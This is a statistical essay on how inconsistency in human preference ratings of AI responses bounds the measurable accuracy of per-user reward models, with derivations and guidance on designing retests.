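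An experiment that rewords the questions could reveal more about the cause than asking the same questions again. If vague questions cause the instability, a more precise question should make the same people more consistent, but rewording shouldn't help much if they have no opinion. The instructions for comparing AI responses could be tested this way. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who switches between these meanings will reverse some answers, while one who keeps to a single meaning will look reliable, and a per-user model can learn that meaning even if the researchers intended another.

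Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on the political scientist John Zaller's account, which falls between the two sides. In his account, people hold many considerations that bear on a question, and their answer depends on which ones come to mind at the time. On Monday, someone judging a cautious chatbot response may think first of its balance, and on Thursday of its evasiveness. Both reactions are sincere, but the variation is noise for a model that can't predict which consideration will come to mind.

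### Looking for missing preferences in existing data

To test how far these problems affect AI feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues re-analysed PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person gave the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points.

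They classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference to report. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as preferences people had constructed on the spot. In one of these, a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. Four looked like task confusion or inattention, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

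These shares cover only cases where the ratings differed, so they don't show how often raters are inconsistent. The classification also relies on the researchers' judgment of which content could support a preference. PRISM participants rated responses in groups, so the same greeting might have looked good beside poor responses and dull beside warmer ones. The ratings would then differ because of context, not because the rater lacked a preference.

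The paper's appendix lists 55% of PRISM rating pairs as inconsistent, a much larger figure, but the analysis matches pairs by the similarity of their prompts. Many of the pairs therefore seem to be ratings of different responses to the same prompt, and those ratings ought to differ.

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared ratings of similar prompts. Across three pairs that they judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. The rate was 24.2% for two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0, and 5.0% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives. The researchers take this as evidence against simple inattention, since they had already excluded people who failed attention checks. Their argument is reasonable for the overall pattern, but a single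 100-point swing could still be a slip. Raters may also have seen real differences between the paired prompts, since on average they rated one of the reactor prompts 15 points more harmful than the other.

The most striking result concerns what happens when researchers remove the less consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by sorting prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculating an inconsistency ratio for each rater in each theme:

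$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme vary about as much as scores picked at random from all their ratings. On average, raters had ratios significantly below 1. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the others. In simulations that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority's harm classification for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

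The paper's headline figure is that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts. This figure may combine the two simulations, since 17 and 11 together would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, while 17 alone would be 18.6% of about 91.

The ratio is a weak measure of the inconsistency that limits a model's accuracy, because it doesn't compare repeated scores of the same prompt. Prompts within a theme differ in severity, and a careful rater should score them differently. A rater who gives five prompts about violence 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and would give the same scores next month, has high variance within the theme but perfect self-agreement. A rater who scores every such prompt 90 without reading closely looks more consistent. The lower harm scores of the "inconsistent" raters may therefore reflect finer distinctions between mild and severe prompts.

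The simulation shows that the choice of raters can change a majority label, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect of filtering on reward models remains an open question. Filtering would also do little for personalization, which aims to predict each person's choices, including those of people who rate harm less severely than others.

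### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Raters may not know their own choices well enough to correct a mistake. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly replace what a person chose and see whether the person notices. Wu ran one with 50 crowdworkers, who each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed one response, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked for a written reason. Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected.

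Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped cases (9.0%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". After the swap, they praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

Participants who did not object to the swap could still have a preference, however. Wu sorted the written reasons using language models, followed by manual checks. Of these reasons, 34.5% matched the response the participant had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one, so these participants apparently remembered what they had liked. Only 21.0% clearly supported the substitute, and 35.5% were too vague to match either response. Some participants may also have noticed the swap without saying so, since nine who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire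 afterwards. The page showed only one response, which made the swap harder to spot than it would be on a platform that keeps both in view.

The experiment doesn't measure how often raters reverse their choices, and Wu lists test-retest stability as future work. Participants recorded their labels before the swap, so it didn't corrupt the labels. The result is more relevant to mistaken clicks. A rater who clicks the wrong button is unlikely to notice when a later page asks for a reason, so written justifications are a poor check on labels.

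Unnoticed errors could even inflate self-agreement on a retest. Wu cites earlier work in which researchers secretly swapped the face a person had chosen, and people carried the altered preference into later choices. If a misclick has the same effect, the rater may repeat the wrong answer on retest, and the two answers will count as consistent. This has not been tested with AI responses.

### Reversals that a model could predict

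Some people change their answers for reasons that a model could learn. For example, a user might always choose the short response on weekdays and the long one at weekends. If the labels are spread evenly over the week, a model without the day as an input does best by always predicting the short response, which is right five times in seven (71%), while a model given the day can reach 100%. This user's retest agreement depends on the interval between sessions. After exactly one week every choice matches, but after three days only 43% do, because most starting days lead from a weekday to a weekend or back.

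A second user learns a subject between two sessions. In the first session, this user picks the simpler of two explanations 90% of the time, and in the second only 10% of the time. Researchers call this kind of lasting change "drift". The user's self-agreement is 82% within either session but 18% across them. A model that keeps predicting the simpler explanation in the second session is right only 10% of the time. A model can correct for drift by using more recent data, so the low agreement across sessions isn't unavoidable noise.

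A third user wants variety and always picks the response they didn't choose last time. Their self-agreement is 0% from one occasion to the next and 100% from the first to the third, and a model that knows the previous choice can predict every answer. Converse recognised that people deliberately switching sides at each interview could also explain his survey data, but he dismissed the idea as nonsensical. Switching is more plausible for someone who asks a chatbot for dinner ideas every week.

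The table adds a user who has no preference and effectively flips a coin. Its values hold if the learner's labels are split evenly between the two sessions.

| User | Self-agreement | Ceiling without context | Ceiling with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short on weekdays, long at weekends | 43% after three days, 100% after a week | 71% | 100% (knows the day) |
| Learns the subject between sessions | 82% within a session, 18% across sessions | 50% | 90% (knows the session) |
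| Always switches from the last choice | 0% on the next occasion, 100% on the one after | 50% | 100% (knows the last choice) |
| Flips a coin | 50% at any interval | 50% | 50% |

Deliberate variation isn't always predictable, though. If a user consistently wants variety but picks at random, a record of their past choices wouldn't help a model predict the next one. This user affects the accuracy ceiling in the same way as someone who doesn't care which response they get. The difference still matters to a designer, because the user who wants variety would be happier with a chatbot that varied its answers.

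## How self-agreement limits measurable accuracy

Researchers often treat a rate of human agreement as the highest accuracy a model can reach. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to argue against this claim in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

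How often a rater agrees with themselves determines a range that must contain the ceiling on measurable accuracy, but it isn't the ceiling itself. The calculation of this range assumes that the rater's answers on different occasions are independent, that the test labels are as noisy as the retested ones, and that the model can't predict the noise.

### The limit for one comparison

Take one rater and one comparison, and let $p$ be the probability that the rater picks the first response on any occasion. Two answers match if the rater picks the first response both times or the second response both times, so self-agreement on this comparison is

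$$s = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

The best model always predicts the response that the rater picks more often. Its expected accuracy is

$$c = \max(p,\, 1-p).$$

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the same quantity to find the lowest possible error in recognising emotions in text. Its result limits a pooled model, because the probability describes an annotator drawn at random from a population. In this section the probability describes one person on a random occasion, so the result limits a per-user model.

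Both formulas become simpler in terms of the margin, $d = |2p - 1|$, which is the gap between the rater's chances of picking each response. A rater who picks one response 80% of the time and the other 20% has a margin of 0.6. Substituting gives

$$c = \frac{1+d}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{1+d^2}{2}.$$

Self-agreement can't exceed the ceiling, because $d^2$ is never larger than $d$ when $d$ lies between 0 and 1. The two are equal only when the rater has no preference ($d = 0$) or always gives the same answer ($d = 1$). They differ most at $d = 0.5$, when the rater picks one response three times in four. Self-agreement is then 62.5% and the ceiling is 75%.

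For a single comparison, self-agreement determines the ceiling exactly, because solving the two equations for $c$ gives $c = (1 + \sqrt{2s-1})/2$. But researchers rarely ask a rater the same question often enough to measure $s$ for every comparison, so they usually have only an average. Different mixtures of easy and close comparisons can produce the same average but different ceilings.

### The limit for a whole dataset

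Let $S$ and $C$ be the averages of $s$ and $c$ over all comparisons. The average margin is then $2C - 1$, and the average squared margin is $2S - 1$.

Self-agreement is at most the ceiling on each comparison, so averaging over comparisons gives the lower bound $S \le C$. The two averages are equal only if the rater is either certain or completely indifferent on every comparison.

For the upper bound, recall that the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Applied to the margin, this gives

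$$(2C-1)^2 = (2S-1) - \mathrm{Var}(d).$$

A variance can't be negative, so $(2C-1)^2 \le 2S-1$. Taking square roots and combining the two bounds gives

$$S \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2S-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling equals the upper bound only if the margin is the same on every comparison. For a given self-agreement rate, the more the margins vary, the lower the ceiling.

| Self-agreement ($S$) | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling | Flip rate at the highest ceiling | Share of coin tosses at the lowest ceiling |
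|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 28% | 80% |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 20% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 11% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% | 20% |

Consider two users who each repeat 80% of their answers. The first has a preference on every comparison but gives the opposite answer 11% of the time, so a perfect model of this user scores 89%. The second always gives the same answer on 60% of comparisons and chooses at random on the other 40%. No model can do better than 50% on the random choices, so the maximum accuracy for this user is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$.

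These users correspond to the two extremes represented by Achen's and Converse's accounts of survey answers. One or two retests are not enough to distinguish them, and a third helps only slightly.

Most real raters probably fall between these extremes. If a rater's choice probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, self-agreement would be 67% and the accuracy ceiling would be 75%. At that level of self-agreement, the ceiling can be anywhere from 67% to 79%.

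### Copying the user's earlier answer

Self-agreement equals the accuracy of a predictor that repeats the user's previous answer to the same comparison. A better model can be more accurate because this predictor is affected by noise in both the earlier answer and the new one.

Let $e$ be the flip rate, the chance that a user's answer differs from their primary label (the answer they would give most often). A predictor that copies the user's earlier answer is wrong when exactly one of the two answers is a flip, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. A model that predicts the primary label is wrong only when the new answer is a flip, which has probability $e$. With a flip rate of 10%, copying is wrong 18% of the time and predicting the primary label is wrong 10% of the time.

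More evidence about the user narrows this gap. For the user who picks A 80% of the time, copying one earlier answer is right 68% of the time. Predicting the majority of three earlier answers is right 74% of the time, and the majority of five 77%, approaching the 80% ceiling. Per-user models seldom have repeated answers to learn from, but they can combine evidence from different comparisons. For example, a user's tendency to prefer short responses will show up in many of their labels, and occasional flips will partly cancel out.

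This relation between copying and perfect prediction has long been known in machine learning. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied a rule that gives each new case the label of the most similar case in the data. With unlimited data, the most similar case becomes practically identical to the new one, so the rule in effect copies a second, independent label for the same case.

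Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, writes $\eta$ for the probability that a case has label 1, and $R^* = E[\min(\eta, 1-\eta)]$ for the lowest error rate any rule can achieve. As the data grow, the error rate of the copying rule approaches

$$2E[\eta(1-\eta)] \;\le\; 2R^*(1-R^*).$$

If a case is one rater facing one comparison, then $\eta$ is the choice probability $p$, the left side is the self-disagreement rate $1-S$, and $R^*$ is $1-C$. The inequality becomes $1-S \le 2C(1-C)$, and solving for $C$ gives the upper bound on the ceiling.

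The original proof placed conditions on how the cases are distributed, but Devroye showed that the result holds for every distribution. For a retest, the result requires neither those conditions nor unlimited data, because the rater judges the same comparison again rather than a similar one.

### Flip rates and primary labels

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, derive the flip rate from retests. Two answers to a question with two options match if neither is a flip, with probability $(1-e)^2$, or if both are, with probability $e^2$. The rate of self-disagreement, $r = 1-S$, is therefore

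$$r = 1 - \big[(1-e)^2 + e^2\big] = 2e - 2e^2.$$

This quadratic equation has two solutions, and the smaller one is the flip rate, because a flip is by definition the less common answer:

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

The flip rate is more than half the self-disagreement rate, since a few pairs of labels match because both were flipped. One group of comments that Gordon and colleagues examined from Jigsaw, a dataset of toxicity judgments, had a self-disagreement rate of 29.1%, which implies a flip rate of just under 18%.

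A model that always predicts a person's primary label has an error rate equal to that person's flip rate $e$, so the accuracy ceiling is $1-e$. If the flip rate varies between comparisons, solving $r = 2e(1-e)$ for $e$, where $r$ is the average self-disagreement rate, gives the lowest possible average flip rate, and the highest is $r$. At 80% self-agreement, the average flip rate is therefore between 11% and 20%, which puts the ceiling between 80% and 89%.

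Some Jigsaw annotators labelled the same comment three or more times, which also allows a check on the formula. Gordon and colleagues treated each annotator's most common answer as the primary label and found that 10.1% of labels differed from it. Their estimate from retests, after grouping comments by how much annotators disagreed with each other, was 11.2%. The first figure should be slightly lower, because at most one of three answers can differ from the most common one. With a true flip rate of 11.2%, counting this way would give about 9.9%.

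The flip rate also makes it possible to estimate how often a model predicts the primary label, which isn't directly observable. Let $t$ be that accuracy and $a$ the accuracy measured against single noisy labels. The model matches a noisy label if it predicts the primary label and the rater doesn't flip, or if it misses the primary label and the rater flips:

$$a = t(1-e) + (1-t)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{a-e}{1-2e}.$$

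Correcting for a flip rate of 11.3% raises a measured accuracy of 70% to 76% against primary labels, and a measured accuracy of 88.7% to 100%. At this flip rate, the correction also widens the gap between two models tested on the same labels by a factor of about 1.3.

For any model that beats chance, the corrected accuracy is at least as high as the measured one. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) reaches the related conclusion that accuracy measured against labels combining several people's judgments can be a lower bound on accuracy against the unseen true labels.

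The correction assumes that the flip rate is the same on every comparison and that the model's errors are unrelated to the rater's flips. Both assumptions fail for the user who is certain on 60% of comparisons and guesses on the rest. A perfect model of this user scores 80%, which the correction should raise to 100%. It gives only 89% with the formula's flip rate of 11.3%, but gives the correct 100% with the true average flip rate of 20%.

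Even with the right average, the correction gives more weight to comparisons with larger margins. Models probably do better on those comparisons, so the corrected figure will tend to overstate how often a model predicts the primary label across all comparisons. The corrected figure may still be more useful, since a wrong prediction matters less when the user has little preference.

Gordon and colleagues object to scoring a model only against primary labels because the model gets no credit for predicting the other label, even when the rater would have accepted it.

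### More than two options and numeric ratings

Many studies let raters declare a tie or choose from a longer scale. Suppose the rater picks option $k$ with probability $p_k$. Then

$$s = \sum_k p_k^2, \qquad c = \max_k p_k.$$

Replacing one factor in each squared term with the largest probability, $c$, can only increase the sum, and the probabilities add up to 1, so $s \le c$. The sum also includes $c^2$ as one of its terms, so $c^2 \le s$. Averaging over comparisons gives

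$$S \le C \le \sqrt{S}.$$

The lower bound is exact if, on every comparison, the rater chooses evenly among the options they ever pick. The upper bound is a little generous when there are few options. With $K$ options, the rater's remaining probability is spread over only $K-1$ alternatives, which tightens the bound to

$$C \le \frac{1+\sqrt{(K-1)(KS-1)}}{K}.$$

At 68% self-agreement, the highest possible accuracy ceiling is 80.0% with two options, 81.4% with three and 82.0% with five. It approaches $\sqrt{0.68}$, or 82.5%, as the number of options grows. Adding a tie option therefore raises the highest possible ceiling only slightly if self-agreement stays the same, but it may change self-agreement considerably.

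For numeric ratings, researchers usually measure accuracy as the correlation between predictions and people's scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, explains that classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, $X = T + E$. Reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If the errors on two occasions are unrelated, the observed scores correlate only because of the true scores, so the test-retest correlation equals $\rho$.

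A model that predicts the true score exactly has a higher correlation with a single observed score, because only one of the two quantities contains error:

$$\mathrm{corr}(T, X) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}} = \sqrt{\rho}.$$

If a person's ratings have a correlation of $\rho = 0.49$ with their own earlier ratings, a model that predicts their true scores perfectly can reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{\rho} = 0.70$ with their ratings. Dividing a model's measured correlation by $\sqrt{\rho}$ estimates its correlation with the true scores. This is a form of the correction for attenuation that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904.

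Recent work applies the same limit to averages over several raters. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the square root of the average rating's reliability as its noise ceiling. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) asked people how safe the streets in photographs looked, with about seven ratings per image. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.525, which gives a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.525}$, or about 0.72. The study's model had a correlation of 0.26 with the average ratings, or about 0.36 after dividing by the ceiling. The paper estimates that the ceiling would be about 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.87 with twenty.

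Both studies estimate reliability from different people's ratings, so they count lasting differences of opinion as noise. That suits a model of the average rater, but estimating the ceiling for a per-user model requires repeated ratings from the same person.

The correlation limit also applies to choices between two responses. If the order of the responses is random, a self-agreement rate of $S$ gives a retest correlation of $2S-1$, and a model that outputs the exact choice probabilities correlates with the labels at $\sqrt{2S-1}$. At 68% self-agreement, the retest correlation is 0.36 and the model's correlation is 0.60. This limit depends only on $S$, whereas the accuracy ceiling also depends on how the noise is distributed across comparisons. Researchers with only one retest could therefore report a correlation alongside accuracy.

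### If the two answers aren't independent

Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it out of habit, which inflates self-agreement. Suppose a user is certain on 36% of comparisons and guesses on the rest. Their true self-agreement and the ceiling on measurable accuracy are then both 68%. If the user remembers and repeats a quarter of their earlier answers, measured self-agreement will be $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.68 = 76\%$. The calculated range for the ceiling would then be 76% to 86%, which is above the true value.

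Longer intervals reduce this problem but leave more time for preferences to change. Suppose a rater picks the first response with probability $p_1$ in the first session and $p_2$ in the second. Self-agreement is then

$$p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

This is a weighted average of $p_2$ and $1-p_2$, so it can't exceed the larger of them. The lower bound therefore still holds for labels from the second session if the model can learn the user's current preference. The upper bound no longer holds, as the user who learned a subject between sessions shows: their self-agreement across sessions was 18%, but a model given the session could reach 90% accuracy.

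Raters' memory of their earlier answers is a more serious problem than changing preferences for anyone who wants to show that a model can still improve, because it can raise even the lower bound of the calculated range above the true ceiling. If preferences have changed, self-agreement will usually be too low, and the range will make a model look closer to its limit than it is.

A self-agreement rate well below 50% on a choice between two options shows that something has gone wrong. One participant in the hate-speech retest, for example, repeated only 20% of their labels. If a rater's choice probabilities are stable and their answers are independent, the answers match at least half the time on average. Below 50%, the formula for the upper bound on accuracy requires the square root of a negative number.

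### If the test labels have different noise

The test labels may be more or less noisy than the answers in a retest. Suppose users flip 5% of their answers when they first label a dataset, but get bored in the retest and flip 20%. Their answers will match on $0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 77\%$ of comparisons, which implies a ceiling of at most 87% if both rounds are assumed to be equally noisy. The true ceiling on the original labels is 95%, so a model that scored 90% would wrongly seem impossibly good.

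The calculated ceiling can also be too high. If only the most careful users return for the retest and they flip 5% of the time, the calculated ceiling will be 95%. If users as a whole flip 20% of the time, the true ceiling will be 80%, and a model at 79% will seem to have 16 points of room to improve when it has only 1.

Processing the labels can also change how noisy they are. Ryan and colleagues dropped pairs of PRISM responses that had similar ratings, which probably removed many of the least stable labels. A self-agreement rate from unfiltered comparisons would therefore set too low a limit on measurable accuracy for the remaining pairs.

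Inoshita treats accuracy against one random annotator and accuracy against a majority vote as separate measures, because a majority vote usually varies less than a single answer. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five votes on each pair. On average, 74.1% of the votes matched the majority's choice, and the paper treats this figure as a natural upper bound for a model that predicts the majority vote. A second bound, 76.7%, assumes that a model is always right when the vote is 5–0 or 4–1 and guesses when it is 3–2. The paper treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect and probably a sign of leaked test data or faulty labels.

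But a model could exceed 78% without any such problem. Suppose every pair has a favourite that each designer picks 69% of the time. With five votes per pair, the two bounds would average 74% and 77%, close to the reported values. A model that always predicted the favourite would match the majority vote on 82% of pairs. The designers' true choice probabilities surely vary, so 82% isn't an estimate of the ceiling for TASTE. The example shows only that the reported figures are compatible with an accuracy above 78%.

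### If the model can predict some of the noise

A model can legitimately exceed the limit if it has information that varied between the test and the retest. For example, if a user picks short responses on weekdays and long ones at weekends, a model can predict every choice when given the day, but is right at most 71% of the time without it.

Extra information never lowers the ceiling on accuracy, because a model can always ignore it. Barreto and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for a model that is given the user's identity. The same argument applies to the time of day, the user's last choice or the position of each response on the screen.

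A retest should therefore keep everything the model can see the same on both occasions and let everything else vary as it does in the test data. For the user who has no preference but picks the left response 80% of the time, a retest that shuffles the order of the responses will give a self-agreement of 50%, which is the right limit for a model that can't see the order. A retest in the same order will give 68%, which puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%, and a model that can see the order can reach 80%.

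Inoshita treats a model that beats the estimated ceiling by more than the margin of error as a warning that the estimate is too low, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the ceiling and the score define a correct answer differently. The margin of error matters because the ceiling limits only expected accuracy, so a model can exceed it by luck on a small test. With an 80% ceiling and 15 test comparisons per user, a perfect model will match every label for about one user in 28.

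Researchers can test for legitimate extra information by removing an input such as position or session and scoring the model again. If accuracy falls back below the limit, the excess came from that input.

Whether the extra accuracy counts as personalization depends on which input it comes from. Knowing the day could help a chatbot write a response that suits the user, but knowing that the user tends to pick the response on the left would not help with that.

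## Estimating the limit from repeated comparisons

To estimate a range for the accuracy ceiling, researchers need a self-agreement rate that applies to the labels in their test set. They can measure this rate by retesting raters, but the design of the retest can shift the result by more than ten percentage points. Some methods of analysing repeated labels also overestimate the ceiling, no matter how many comparisons the raters repeat.

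### Designing the retest

Researchers should draw the repeated comparisons at random from the test set after all filtering. Raters should see exactly the same text both times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* stored each pair of responses for this purpose. If a language model had written new responses for the second session, raters might have changed their choices because the text was different.

To check whether memory or changing preferences affect the result, researchers can repeat a random half of the comparisons after a few days and the other half after two weeks. If raters agree with their earlier answers at similar rates in both halves, neither is likely to matter much. If the later rate is lower, either could be the cause. Hiding earlier answers and mixing the repeats with new comparisons makes it harder for raters to recognise what they have already judged.

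Shuffling the responses again in the second session keeps about half the repeats in their original order and swaps the rest. Researchers should record which response the rater chose, regardless of its side, and calculate self-agreement separately for the two halves. The difference between the two rates measures the effect of position. The average of the two rates is the right figure for a model that can't see the order, provided the original study also shuffled the responses.

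A few comparisons between two identical responses can also show whether individual raters tend to pick one side. Suppose half the raters pick the left side 80% of the time when they have no preference, and the other half pick the right side 80% of the time. The two sides will be equally popular overall, which hides the habit. But if raters see each identical pair twice, they will choose the same side both times in 68% of cases, compared with 50% if they had no habit. These pairs should not count towards self-agreement, because they don't appear in the test set.

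Ties should also be handled the same way as in the test set. If a rater picks A 50% of the time, B 20% of the time and "about the same" 30% of the time, those choices can give three different self-agreement rates, depending on how ties are handled.

| Treatment of ties | Self-agreement |
|---|---|
| "About the same" is a third answer | 38% |
| The first answer must be a preference, and a tie in the retest is a mismatch | 41% |
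| Both answers must be preferences | 59% |

If the test set leaves out ties, the best model always predicts A and is right $50/70 = 71\%$ of the time. Only the 59% rate gives the correct range of 59% to 71%. If the test set keeps ties as a third answer, the best model scores 50%, and the corresponding rate is 38%. A mismatch rule like the one in the middle row corresponds to neither test set.

Leaving out every repeat with a tie gives extra weight to comparisons on which the rater seldom ties. A follow-up question asking which response the rater would pick if they had to choose avoids this, as long as the original study also asked it.

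### Margins of error

In the memory study, participants repeated 34 of their 46 strong preferences, or 73.9%, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 60% to 84%. If the true rate were 60%, participants would repeat about 28 of the 46 on average, and 34 would be near the top of the range that chance usually produces. If it were 84%, the average would be about 39, and 34 would be near the bottom of the range.

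The range of possible ceilings is even wider. The ceiling could be as low as 60% if the self-agreement rate is 60%, and as high as 91% if the rate is 84%. The study's reward model, which scored 72.8%, could be at its limit or as much as 18 points below it.

These figures ignore that the 46 comparisons came from only ten people. The hate-speech retest gives an idea of how much this matters. Its participants' self-agreement rates had a standard deviation of 15.7 points, part of which comes from estimating each rate from only 96 texts. The textbook chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab explains how to correct for this by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance. The corrected standard deviation is about 15 points, and differences between people account for about 12% of the variance in whether an answer matches.

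When each rater repeats $m$ comparisons, and a share $\rho$ of the variance comes from differences between raters, the effective number of independent repeats is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.12$ and an average of 4.6 repeats per person, the 46 comparisons are equivalent to about 32 independent ones, which widens the interval to 57–86%. The table applies the same formula to different ways of collecting 300 repeats, assuming self-agreement of about 70%.

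| Raters | Repeats per rater | Effective number | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 67 | ±11 points |
| 30 | 10 | 144 | ±7 points |
| 60 | 5 | 203 | ±6 points |
| 150 | 2 | 268 | ±5 points |

Collecting a few repeats from each of many raters gives the most precise estimate of average self-consistency. This is enough to estimate the average ceiling, because the bounds hold for averages over raters and comparisons together. A single user's ceiling is much harder to estimate, since 30 repeats from that person leave a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

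Researchers can also calculate the interval without a formula by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times and measuring how much the result varies. Each draw should keep all of a rater's repeats together. If several raters judged the same comparisons, the comparisons need resampling too. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020), an experiment on how well neural networks predict human judgments of images, resampled both people and images 100,000 times. With only ten raters, a bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow.

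### Selecting comparisons by the strength of the first answer

The memory study's benchmark is the self-agreement rate for comparisons that participants had first rated "much better". This benchmark doesn't match the study's test labels, which are all strong preferences, because the answers in the retest could have any strength.

Suppose a rater gives the following answers to one comparison on different occasions:

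| Answer | Share of occasions |
|---|---|
| A much better | 50% |
| A slightly better | 25% |
| B slightly better | 20% |
| B much better | 5% |

The rater prefers A 75% of the time overall, but A's share of strong preferences is $50/55 = 91\%$. A model that always predicts A will therefore match 91% of the labels in a test set of strong preferences. If researchers repeat those comparisons and accept any answer in the second session, the two answers will agree only $0.91 \times 0.75 + 0.09 \times 0.25 = 70\%$ of the time. Putting 70% into the formula gives a highest possible ceiling of 82%, nine points below the true ceiling.

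The mistake happens because a strong answer is more reliable than the ordinary answer it is compared with. Filtering both sessions corrects it in this example, since two strong answers agree 83% of the time, which gives the correct upper bound of 91%. But this discards data, because many strong first answers will be weaker the second time, and it again gives more weight to comparisons that usually get strong answers.

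The memory study's 73.9% may therefore be too low a benchmark for its model, even apart from the small sample and the treatment of ties. The published counts don't show how many second answers were also strong, so the size of the error is unknown.

### Treating the most common answer as the truth

Another shortcut is to take each rater's most common answer as the truth and count how often their labels match it. With two labels per comparison, this fails badly. If the labels agree, both match the "truth". If they differ, the researcher has to pick one, and exactly half of the labels match it. The calculated ceiling is

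$$S + \frac{1-S}{2} = \frac{1+S}{2}.$$

A rater who tosses a coin every time has a self-agreement rate $S$ of 50%, so the formula $(1+S)/2$ gives a ceiling of 75%, although no model can do better than 50%. The formula overestimates the ceiling whenever $S$ is below 100%.

More labels reduce the error but don't remove it. The table shows the average ceiling this method would produce for a rater who chooses by coin toss and for one who picks A 80% of the time.

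| Labels per comparison | Coin tosser | Picks A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 81% |
| 10 | 62% | 80% |
| 50 | 56% | 80% |
| True ceiling | 50% | 80% |

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) considered the same calculation for labels from different people and showed that the error has a limit that shrinks as the number of labels grows. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved a tighter limit. They also proved that the calculation never overstates the lowest achievable error on average, which means that it never understates the ceiling. With $m$ labels per comparison, the average overstatement of the ceiling is at most the average over comparisons of

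$$\min\left\{\frac{p(1-p)}{m\,|2p-1|},\; \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}\right\}.$$

For clear preferences, the error falls in proportion to $1/m$. For comparisons close to 50–50, where raters contradict themselves most, it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the coin tosser's figure is still six points too high after 50 labels.

With five labels per comparison, a safer method is to predict each label from the majority of the other four, breaking ties at random, so that no label helps predict itself. This understates the ceiling on average, while the simpler method overstates it. For the rater who picks A 80% of the time, the true ceiling is 80%, this method gives 74%, and the simpler one gives 81%.

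Even a large number of labels won't help if people gave them under different conditions from the test labels. Ushio and colleagues calculated the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after combining its categories into two classes. With about 50 extra labels for each of 10,000 images, the error in the calculation was at most 0.3 percentage points. But the extra labels came from people who saw shrunken versions of the photographs, whereas the original labels were in effect made from the full-size ones. The calculated lowest possible error was higher than the error rate of an existing image classifier. A preference study would run the same risk if the original raters used large screens and the retest used phones.

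### Asking three or four times

One retest leaves a wide range for the ceiling because it doesn't reveal how the noise is spread across comparisons. A second doesn't reveal it either, because the chance that three answers to one comparison all agree is

$$p^3 + (1-p)^3 = \frac{3s-1}{2}.$$

The probability that a rater gives the same answer all three times depends only on $s$, the self-agreement for that comparison. If self-agreement averages 80%, raters will give the same answer three times on 70% of comparisons, however the noise is distributed across comparisons. The third answer makes the estimate of self-agreement more precise, since each comparison now has three pairs of answers, but it doesn't narrow the range for the ceiling on measured accuracy.

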